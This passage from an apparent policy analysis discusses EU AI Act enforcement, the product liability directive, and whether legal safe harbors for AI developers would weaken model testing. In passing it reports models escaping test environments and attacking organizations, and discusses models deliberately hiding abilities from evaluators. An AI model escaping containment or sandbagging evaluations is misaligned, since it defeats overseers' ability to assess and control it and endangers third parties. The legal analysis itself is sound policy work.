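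Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed.

That second exception is stricter than the one in Illinois's SB 3444, which didn't require a developer to run any tests on the new model. Under the code, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The exception also applies only if there are no reasonable grounds to think the old model's risks are unacceptable. Evidence that the old test used too small a budget could provide such grounds. The developer would then have six months to find another model for comparison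 or complete the steps it had skipped.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model and order a recall. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

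The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of the most capable models extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke out of test environments and attacked other organizations. Both companies had already volunteered documents that the office found insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

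*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual sales, or up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

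The two companies may be able to rely on the Act's exemption for research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources, however, said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The hospital developer couldn't use this exemption because it had put its model on the market. It also couldn't be sure what the AI Office would accept, since no public decision appears to have settled how much elicitation Article 55 requires.

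### Compensation without proof of carelessness

A fine would not go to the patient's family, so they would seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. The directive covers products first placed on the EU market after December 8, 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products, so a model released in April 2026 would fall under rules that don't mention software.

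The new directive expressly treats software as a product. Its introduction says that this includes software used over the internet. It also says that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* also notes. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gave away its model's weights to attract customers would probably struggle to qualify for this exclusion. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU.

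Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of nonprofessional data. The patient's family could therefore claim, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its network. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand would be liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent lost.

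EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write these rules into national law, and in early December it was unclear how many would meet the deadline. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to seek damages from the state for the delay.

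### Was the model defective?

The family must prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the death. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and relevant safety requirements.

The developer's best argument may be that a model isn't defective just because a criminal can misuse it, any more than a kitchen knife is. The family would reply that developers train models to refuse requests for computer worms, so the public can reasonably expect those refusals to work. The family could add that the AI Act requires developers to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. Both arguments are plausible, and the answer may depend on how easily the man got the model to help, since people can't expect a safeguard to be perfect.

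The passed evaluation matters less here than in an American negligence suit, because the issue is how safe the model was, not how reasonable the developer's decisions were. The evaluation might still help show that the ability was hard to bring out, and following the code would be relevant to whether the developer met the applicable safety requirements.

A violation of safety law could help the family much more than compliance helps the developer. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The family would argue that the 2-million-token test violated Article 55. The developer could answer that Article 55 regulates how companies test, not product safety, and that it aims to prevent large-scale harm rather than a single death. Courts haven't resolved this. Violating the code alone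 wouldn't trigger the presumption, because the code is voluntary.

The family could also get evidence more easily than in many traditional European lawsuits, which have nothing like American discovery. Under Article 9, once the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The report to the AI Office would be an obvious document to request, because it describes the elicitation. The court can protect trade secrets, but if the developer fails to disclose what it must, the court will presume that the model was defective.

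Article 10 also helps the family when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the harm. If the family shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The expert's demonstration that the model could write the worm might be enough to show this. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm, such as the attacker's crime, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. In the California example, a developer with 30% of the fault paid $5 million of a $12 million award. Under the directive, it would owe the full $12 million if the court found the model defective and awarded the same amount, though it could still try to recover some of the money from the attacker.

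### Defects that testing could have revealed

Article 11 provides a defense when a defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This is much narrower than a regulatory compliance defense. It would help a manufacturer if the law had required the dangerous design, much as federal law prevented American makers of generic drugs from changing their labels. Nothing in the AI Act requires a developer to sell a model that can write computer worms, so following the Act wouldn't be enough to establish this defense.

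The developer would probably rely on the defense for undiscoverable defects, which requires it to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't make it possible to discover the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the similar defense in the 1985 directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not the usual practice in the industry. But that knowledge must have been accessible at the time. The court's adviser in the case gave the example of a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published only in a local Chinese-language journal, which a European manufacturer couldn't be expected to know about.

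A dangerous ability that better elicitation would have revealed is therefore usually a discoverable defect. The developer in the example could have raised its token budget, made more attempts or fine-tuned the model, all methods described in research published before January 2027. The developer would lose the defense even if most of its competitors also stopped at 2 million tokens.

| What would have revealed the ability | Could the developer call it undiscoverable? |
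|---|---|
| More attempts or a larger token budget | No |
| Fine-tuning with a published method | No |
| A rival's secret technique | Probably, because the knowledge wasn't accessible |
| A technique published after release, for a model on the developer's servers | Probably not, if it came out before the attack |
| A technique published after the attack | Probably |

The fourth row follows from the directive's treatment of products that stay under the manufacturer's control, including software it can still update. The defense refers to knowledge at the time of release "or during the period" of control. The wording is awkward, and a developer might argue that only knowledge at release matters. The more natural reading is that the defect must have remained undiscoverable while the developer could still do something about it. Under that reading, if researchers published a new elicitation method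 in June 2027, the developer would have a strong reason to retest its model before the September attack.

The defense also doesn't mention cost. If the model wrote a working worm once in 100,000 attempts and each attempt cost $10 (both figures are invented), testers would need about 300,000 attempts, costing $3 million, for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. An American jury might decide that a reasonable company wouldn't spend that much, but under the directive the defect would still be discoverable. The developer could more convincingly argue that such a rare failure isn't a defect.

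A model that deliberately hides its abilities is a harder case. The developer would have to prove that no accessible method could have exposed them, which the family's expert could disprove by exposing them with one. Even if no such method existed, a court might still reject the defense because researchers had warned about this danger for years. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the defense to a mineral water bottle that exploded, because manufacturers already knew that bottles could have hairline cracks, even if they couldn't find every one. A court might not extend that reasoning to AI, though, because a hidden ability would be in every copy of a model, unlike a crack in one bottle.

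Some countries may not allow the defense at all. The directive lets them keep existing laws that exclude it, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products under the old rules. A country can also exclude it for specific kinds of products if this serves the public interest. But no EU country could give developers a complete defense for passing a private certifier's tests, as California's original SB 813 would have done, because the directive forbids national laws that limit an injured person's rights under it.

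### What remains for national fault law

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sued over AI under national rules that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law.

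The withdrawal matters most to people and organizations that can't use the product liability directive. The German hospital, for example, would have to sue for its network costs under national law and would normally have to prove that the developer was at fault. The developer's evaluation would matter much as it would in an American negligence suit. German law also imposes liability for breaking a statute that protects particular people, but the hospital would have to convince a court that Article 55 is such a statute.

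The product liability directive also doesn't cover most harm from unreleased models, because a manufacturer has a defense if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an experimental model escaped from an American laboratory and shut down the German hospital, the patient's family would probably have to rely on national fault law too.

In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive the liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That doesn't answer van Sparrentak's point, because the AI Act lets the Commission punish a developer without giving an injured person any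 right to compensation.

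## Would legal protection lock in weak testing?

European law holds a developer liable for a defective model no matter how carefully the developer tested it. American bills have instead offered developers legal protection in return for testing. Supporters of these bills expect developers to test more to earn the protection, while critics expect them to do only the minimum required. The outcome depends on how much the tests cost, how much harm they prevent, and how often victims would otherwise recover damages.

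### What a developer would choose

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model will cause $1 billion of harm if released. A cheap test costs $1 million and catches half of all dangerous models. A deep test, with larger token budgets, more attempts and fine-tuning, costs $5 million and catches 90% of them. Once a dangerous model is caught, the developer can fix it at no cost.

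With no test, the expected harm is $20 million. The cheap test reduces it to $10 million and the deep test to $2 million. The table adds the cost of each test to the damages the developer should expect to pay.

| Legal rule | Cheap test | Deep test | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $11 million | $7 million | Deep |
| Either test earns immunity | $1 million | $5 million | Cheap |
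| Only the deep test earns immunity | $11 million | $5 million | Deep |
| Victims recover 20% of the time, no immunity | $3 million | $5.4 million | Cheap |
| Victims recover 20% of the time, only the deep test earns immunity | $3 million | $5 million | Cheap |

Under full liability, the developer runs the deep test because an extra $4 million of testing saves it $8 million in damages. If the cheap test is enough for immunity, extra testing saves the developer nothing, so the developer runs the cheap test and victims bear the remaining $10 million of expected harm. Critics fear this lock-in, but it disappears if only the deep test qualifies the developer for immunity.

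In the last two rows, victims recover only 20% of the time, perhaps because they can't trace an attack to a particular model or prove causation. The developer then expects to pay $2 million in damages after a cheap test. Even complete immunity isn't worth another $4 million of testing, so a legislature that wants the deep test has to require it.

In this example, offering immunity for deep testing changes the developer's choice only if victims would otherwise recover between 40% and 50% of the time. Below 40%, the developer rejects the offer. Above 50%, it would have run the deep test anyway, and immunity just shifts up to $2 million of expected losses to the victims. The range is wider when the best available test is worse. If the deep test caught only 75% of dangerous models, the range would run from 40% to 80%, but immunity would leave victims with $5 million of expected losses.

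These figures assume strict liability, so an unprotected developer pays even if it tested well. Under negligence law, a court that judged testing accurately would excuse a developer that ran the deep test but not one that ran only the cheap test. That would give developers the incentives in the third row without a statute. The example also assumes that the developer knows how well each test works, and it leaves out legal fees, damage to reputation and differences in the size of harms.

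The least realistic assumption is probably that fixing a dangerous model costs nothing. If the fix caused a delay costing more than $500 million, even a fully liable developer would prefer the cheap test, because the deep test would find more problems to fix.

### Combining lawsuits with safety rules

Economists have long studied the problem in the last two rows. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits with safety rules as ways of making companies careful. Shavell assumes that companies know more than a regulator about the harm they could cause, so the threat of damages can lead each company to take the care that suits its own risks. But the threat weakens if victims may not sue or the company can't pay. A company that would cause harm h acts as if the harm were only q × min(h, y), where q is the chance of a suit and y is the company's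 assets. A developer that could pay for a $1 billion disaster but has only a 20% chance of being sued therefore takes the same care as one that is certain to be sued but has only $200 million.

A safety rule works even if nobody sues. But a regulator that can't tell which companies are more dangerous has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell concluded that combining rules and lawsuits is often best, with less strict rules than there would be without lawsuits.

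In his numerical example, each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without lawsuits, the best rule requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. If victims sue 90% of the time and each company has $80,000, the best rule requires only $70, because the threat of damages leads most companies to spend more than that. If victims sue half the time and each company has $60,000, the best rule again requires $86.12, and lawsuits add no benefit.

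The $70 rule is good enough only because companies that meet it can still be sued. If a legislature gave immunity to every company that met it, the most dangerous companies would cut their spending to $70. A minimum designed to work alongside lawsuits is therefore too low to replace them. California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois set minimums of this kind, and their savings clauses keep lawsuits available. Adding immunity for compliance to one of these laws would remove the threat of lawsuits that makes its modest requirements tolerable.

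Shavell's companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compares the two methods by who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay, whether they will be sued, and what each method costs to run. For frontier AI, this points toward lawsuits for harms a large developer could pay for, like the hospital attack, and toward mandatory rules for catastrophes it couldn't.

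### When nobody knows what a court will demand

A company that is sure to be sued and able to pay may still take too little care if it can't predict the legal standard. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen worked this out for negligence law in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987; journal version 1990). They write a company's expected cost as C(x) + A(x)R(x), where C(x) is the cost of taking care x, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the chance that a court will later find that much care inadequate.

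When a company spends more on care, it reduces the harm and makes a finding of negligence less likely. If the standard is only slightly uncertain, companies tend to take too much care, because a little extra spending makes them almost safe from liability. If the standard is very uncertain, extra spending barely changes the odds in court, and they take too little. The paper's example of a very uncertain standard is the one for genetic engineering, which was then a new technology. The standard for elicitation is similarly uncertain now, since no court has decided how much is enough.

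A mandatory minimum helps when companies would otherwise take too little care and makes matters worse when they would take too much. Kolstad and colleagues also found that the minimum should generally be lower than the ideal level of care if companies can still be sued for negligence. They reached the same conclusion as Shavell without assuming that companies escape suits or go bankrupt.

### Arguments for a compliance defense

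Viscusi, Rowland and colleagues (1994), in *Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation*, argue that a drug company that complied with federal drug law generally shouldn't face tort liability. They accept that lawsuits are useful where regulation deters too little risk. But they think the FDA's rules are strict enough, so tort law should ensure that companies obey them. They also argue that courts have set no meaningful standards for drug labels and often make mistakes.

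Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that if the FDA already determines how much a company spends on safety, lawsuits raise the price of its products without making them safer, and fewer patients can afford them. They would keep liability for fraud.

Both arguments depend on a demanding regulator. They describe something like the third row of the table, with the FDA making sure that companies run the deep test. Even for drugs, RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* concludes that nobody can determine whether the social benefits of liability exceed its costs. No agency currently decides how thoroughly an American developer must test its model, so these arguments can't yet support protection for frontier AI.

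Protection could still improve testing by making the law more predictable. Suppose a developer thinks a jury would find the cheap test careless 45% of the time and the deep test careless 35% of the time. Its expected cost is $5.5 million with the cheap test and $5.7 million with the deep one, so it chooses the cheap test. If a statute guaranteed that the deep test would count as careful, the expected cost of the deep test would fall to $5 million and the developer would choose it.

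A legislature could also offer legal protection to bring developers into a voluntary system, where outsiders see their tests and compare them with other companies' tests. California removed this incentive from SB 813 before passing it. Governments could encourage participation without taking away victims' claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments require the AI companies they buy from to undergo audits and carry explicit insurance for AI risks.

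### Choosing not to know

Another argument for protection is that liability can punish a company for learning about its own product. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, found that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and held tort law partly responsible. A person who blames a chemical for cancer must produce scientific evidence that it can cause the disease, and usually has no case if the manufacturer never did the research. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that does the research faces what Wagner calls the "penalty for knowledge", because it may produce the evidence that victims need, and even an exemplary testing program doesn't reliably protect it in court.

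Ignorance of a product's dangers protects an AI developer less than it protects a chemical company. Decades of exposure to a chemical are hard to reconstruct, but an expert can run a preserved copy of an AI model and show what it could do. Ignorance would protect a developer much more under a statute like Illinois's SB 3444, which excused ordinary carelessness in testing.

The penalty for knowledge applies more directly to AI, since test records can show a jury what the company knew. Suppose victims recover 55% of the time whichever test the developer runs. Including expected damages, the deep test costs the developer $6.1 million and the cheap test $6.5 million, so it chooses the deep test. But if the deep test's records raised the victims' chance of recovery to 90%, that test would cost $6.8 million and the developer would switch to the cheap one. Immunity for deep testing would remove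 this penalty.

Wagner proposed dealing with both problems at once. If a manufacturer had not done minimal testing, courts would presume that its product caused a victim's serious illness, as long as the victim had been exposed to the product and it might have caused the illness. If it had done minimal testing, the ordinary rules would apply. If it had done state-of-the-art testing, found a low risk and made the results public, it would be immune, even if later research showed that the product was harmful. The manufacturer would have to prove that its testing met the standard.

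An AI version of Wagner's plan could presume that an untested model made an attack possible, leave a developer that ran basic tests to defend an ordinary negligence claim, and protect one that ran and published the best available tests. Unlike SB 3444, this would put developers at greater risk of liability if they didn't test. But the plan needs a clear checklist because the consequences of failing to meet it are so severe. For minimal testing, Wagner suggested a single laboratory test using salmonella bacteria, which scientists had already run for years, but a checklist of token budgets for AI tests could be obsolete before the first case came to trial.

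Wagner later argued in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and investigate what they have chosen not to learn. A safe harbor that required only honest disclosure would leave out the duty to investigate.

### How protection could freeze a test

Once a developer has earned immunity, it has no legal reason to improve its testing. Suppose another check costs $500,000 and would prevent $1 million of expected harm by catching half of the dangerous models that the deep test misses. A fully liable developer would pay for the check, but an immune developer would save nothing by doing so.

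A test can also get worse with age. Suppose attackers get better tools, and by the end of the year the deep test turns out to have caught only 60% of dangerous models instead of 90%. The expected harm rises from $2 million to $8 million. Permanent immunity would remove the strong reason to test again that a developer would have if it were liable for that harm.

Legal protection could make the standard harder to change. Every company that qualified under an old standard would have to spend more to meet a stricter one, so the industry would have a reason to lobby against revisions. Without protection, companies would still dislike the expense, but failing to meet a better published standard would already raise their risk in court. Protection also reduces the number of lawsuits, which makes it less likely that discovery will reveal how companies really test.

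All the arguments for protection assume that someone can define a demanding test and keep the definition current. The European Union's code comes closest, but it gives no numbers. Until someone does this better, a broad immunity is more likely to fall in the second row of the table than the third.

### What companies and doctors have done

The closest real experiment with immunity for passing the deep test followed *Riegel v. Medtronic*. That decision protects medical devices that passed the FDA's most rigorous and costly review, as Gentry and McMichael (2020) describe it in *Responses to Liability Immunization*. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* says the claims it blocks include negligent testing.

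*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading device companies between 1995 and 2020. Lawsuits over devices with the strictest approval fell after the decision. When companies did face large groups of lawsuits, devices that came out during or after the litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging partly by reports of deaths and injuries. But during the litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product in the affected category. The slowdown didn't spread to other kinds of device, new products recovered soon after the cases ended, and patenting didn't decline.

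If lawsuits lead to safer devices and *Riegel* reduced lawsuits, the decision may have weakened the pressure to make approved devices safer. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because the safety finding compares devices before and after litigation rather than before and after *Riegel*. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to AI. The FDA's strict review replaced some of the pressure that *Riegel* removed, and an AI developer relying on its own tests would have no such review. On the other hand, a seven-year slowdown in one product category might do much more damage to a company whose entire business is one family of models.

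A 2018 Ohio law is closer to the AI proposals. It gives a business that suffers a data breach an affirmative defense to tort claims that it failed to take reasonable security measures, if it had a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. The law takes account of the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. When a framework changes, the business has a year to update its program.

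No well-known study shows whether Ohio's law led companies to improve their security or reduced breaches, so the law is better evidence of what a legislature can write than of how companies respond. Its goal was also easier to achieve than an AI law's would be, because widely used cybersecurity frameworks already existed and companies have their own reasons to prevent breaches, which disrupt their business and drive away customers. By contrast, a developer whose model helps an attacker may suffer much less than the victim does. A year is also too long to keep using an outdated cyber evaluation.

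In a 2014 study in the journal *Health Affairs*, Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon. They estimated that a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for doctors who followed approved treatment guidelines, would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only about 1% of the claims. They thought a safe harbor might do more good by encouraging doctors to follow guidelines, which could prevent injuries.

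The study tested old claims against a rule that Oregon didn't have, so it couldn't show whether the rule would have changed doctors' behavior. But it suggests that a safe harbor may be worth little to the people it is meant to motivate, since it helps only if a guideline covers the disputed decision and the doctor followed it. An AI safe harbor tied to a few tests could have the same problem, because the harm might come from an ability the tests didn't cover. A broader safe harbor would be worth more to developers, but it would also protect them from claims over dangers they hadn't tested for properly.

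### Conditions that could keep protected tests up to date

A legislature that still wanted to offer protection could attach conditions, most importantly a standard for elicitation, since without one a minimal test would qualify. A standard with fixed numbers is easy to check but goes out of date. A phrase like "appropriate elicitation" lasts longer but gives developers little certainty.

A standard could instead specify what testers must show. For example, it could require them to keep raising the token budget until doubling it adds less than one percentage point to the score, and to match likely attackers' time, money and tools. If the score never leveled off, the developer would have to treat the model as more capable than the test showed. The standard could also require testers to recover abilities that someone else had hidden in a practice model, as in the password experiments. That would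 give a rough estimate of how many dangerous models a test catches, although an ability that researchers hide may be easier to recover than one nobody knows about.

Who sets the tests also matters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose the measures and criteria instead of checking tests the company has already selected. This would make it harder for a developer to pick tasks its model is bad at. But it would do little if developers could seek out the most lenient auditor, so the proposal would forbid that and set up an independent body that oversees auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

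A court can't reserve protection for the deep test unless it can tell which test the developer ran. The developer should therefore have to report the details that McCaslin and colleagues recommend, along with its token budgets and how the score changed as effort increased. Spending is a poor substitute for these details because a wasteful test can be expensive and still weak.

Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept some reports of device problems, covering 100 product categories, in a system that it never opened to the public. Galasso and Luo found that the public availability of such reports substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. An AI law that sent test details only to a regulator could likewise make it harder for victims to learn that they had a claim. Some details would help attackers, but an auditor could check those and publish a summary.

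Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. For a cyber evaluation, an assumption might be that attackers can't afford more than 10 million tokens per task. A safe harbor could expire in the same way, with a fixed limit of perhaps six months in case nobody notices the change. Expiry affects behavior only if the protection depends on whether the developer is certified when the harm happens, as it did in the first version of SB 813. If a valid certificate at release protects the developer against liability for every later harm, the developer has little reason to renew it.

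Letting legal protection expire works badly for models whose weights are public, since retesting might reveal a danger when it is too late to do anything. A law could require a larger safety margin before developers release the weights. It could also deny such models long-term protection, which would be hard on developers that tested well but would leave victims with a claim.

A developer should have to test again after a significant change to the model or its tools, a serious incident, or the publication of a better elicitation method. This duty should depend on what was publicly known rather than what the developer knew, to remove the advantage that the RISE Act would give a developer that doesn't look for failures. The deadline should allow time for careful work, perhaps a few weeks for a cyber test, and trivial changes should be exempt so that developers don't delay useful security fixes.

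*Loss of protection for withheld results.* A developer that hides a worrying score should lose its immunity. An injured person should be able to prove the concealment in court without having to wait for a regulator to find it, as many Michigan patients did. Audits can't yet replace this penalty. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and only the highest could rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two aren't feasible yet.

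On its own, though, this condition penalizes knowledge in the way Wagner describes, because a developer that never runs the deep test has no bad result to hide. The condition works properly only if a standard also requires the deep test and if a developer can report a bad result, fix the problem and keep its protection.

The law could offer developers that met the standard a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care instead of immunity. Suppose victims could rebut it 60% of the time after a cheap test but only 10% of the time after a deep one. The developer's expected costs would be $7 million with the cheap test and $5.2 million with the deep one, so it would test deeply even though either test earned the presumption. But if the law required such strong evidence for rebuttal that victims succeeded only 20% of the time after a cheap test, the expected cost with that test would fall to $3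 million and the developer would choose it.

As with SB 813, a presumption would let a jury consider new elicitation methods but might attract fewer developers. It also wouldn't help in the last row of the table, where victims recover damages so rarely that no form of protection is worth the cost of the deep test.

The main recommendations from Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith safety researchers and auditors, but they don't include a safe harbor for developers. Auditors would have to follow established best practices, and the protection couldn't leave a gap in liability. An auditor that ignored best practices on elicitation could therefore lose its protection, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a careless assessor keep it.
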